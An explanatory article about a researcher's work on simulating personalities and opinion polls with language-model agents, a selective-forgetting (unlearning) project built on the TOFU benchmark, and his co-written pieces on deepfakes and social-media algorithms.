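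Mercer and colleagues concluded that the agents relied on stereotypes, such as the introverted software engineer, and that crediting language models with real personality traits was not meaningful. If Swatton's findings on vote choice are right, stereotypes would be an especially poor basis for simulated opinion polls, because a model that inferred people's politics from their age and job would make the electorate look more predictable than it is.

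Newer models seem to imitate people better, but not in every respect. In *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, Huang reports, with reservations about the finer patterns, that agents based on newer models gave answers closer to people's on a short personality test. Mercer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Huang's team in which agents took risks much as people with similar personalities do, but did not resemble them in ethical dilemmas. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova found pronounced differences in how six models expressed the same assigned traits. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that the creators of a personality test for chatbots also showed that the traits can be manipulated. A simulated survey could therefore give different results depending on the model and the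 instructions, even if each result looked plausible.

### Forgetting and other technical projects

Swatton's 2024 project on selective forgetting was about unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a language model after training. The difficulty is doing this without damaging the model's other knowledge. The team built on TOFU, a benchmark that tests unlearning with questions about invented authors, so that a model cannot have learned the answers in its original training.

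ARC lists two research questions for the project. The first was whether the breadth of a concept affects how well a model can forget it. To test this, the team created a new set of questions about publishers, authors and individual books, in order from broadest to narrowest. The second was whether removing a relationship harms unrelated knowledge. For example, a model that forgets which company published an author should still be able to answer where the author was born. The team labelled each question with the publishers, authors and books it mentioned so they could check for such damage. The project page does not report the results.

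Swatton lists reports on dataset similarity and on choosing between transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. He also lists *Closed-Domain Event Extraction*, which reviews research on finding events in text when the user has specified the event types in advance.

### Signed views on AI

Swatton has published little opinion about AI as sole author. He says on his *Writing* page that he published two posts in his newsletter, *Dysfunctional Programming*, and then neglected it. The page also lists two pieces on AI that he co-wrote for general readers: a 2024 explainer on deepfakes with Leblanc, and *Patterns, Not People*, a 2025 CETaS article with Mercer and Martin about simulated personalities.

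The *Renewal* essay comes closest to a personal view, though it concerns the algorithms that select social media posts rather than AI-generated content. Swatton argued that platform owners such as Elon Musk can distort people's beliefs about public opinion by changing what the algorithm shows them. Unlike deception by deepfakes, this could happen even if every post were genuine. He wrote the essay in an independent capacity, so it does not represent the Alan Turing Institute's position.
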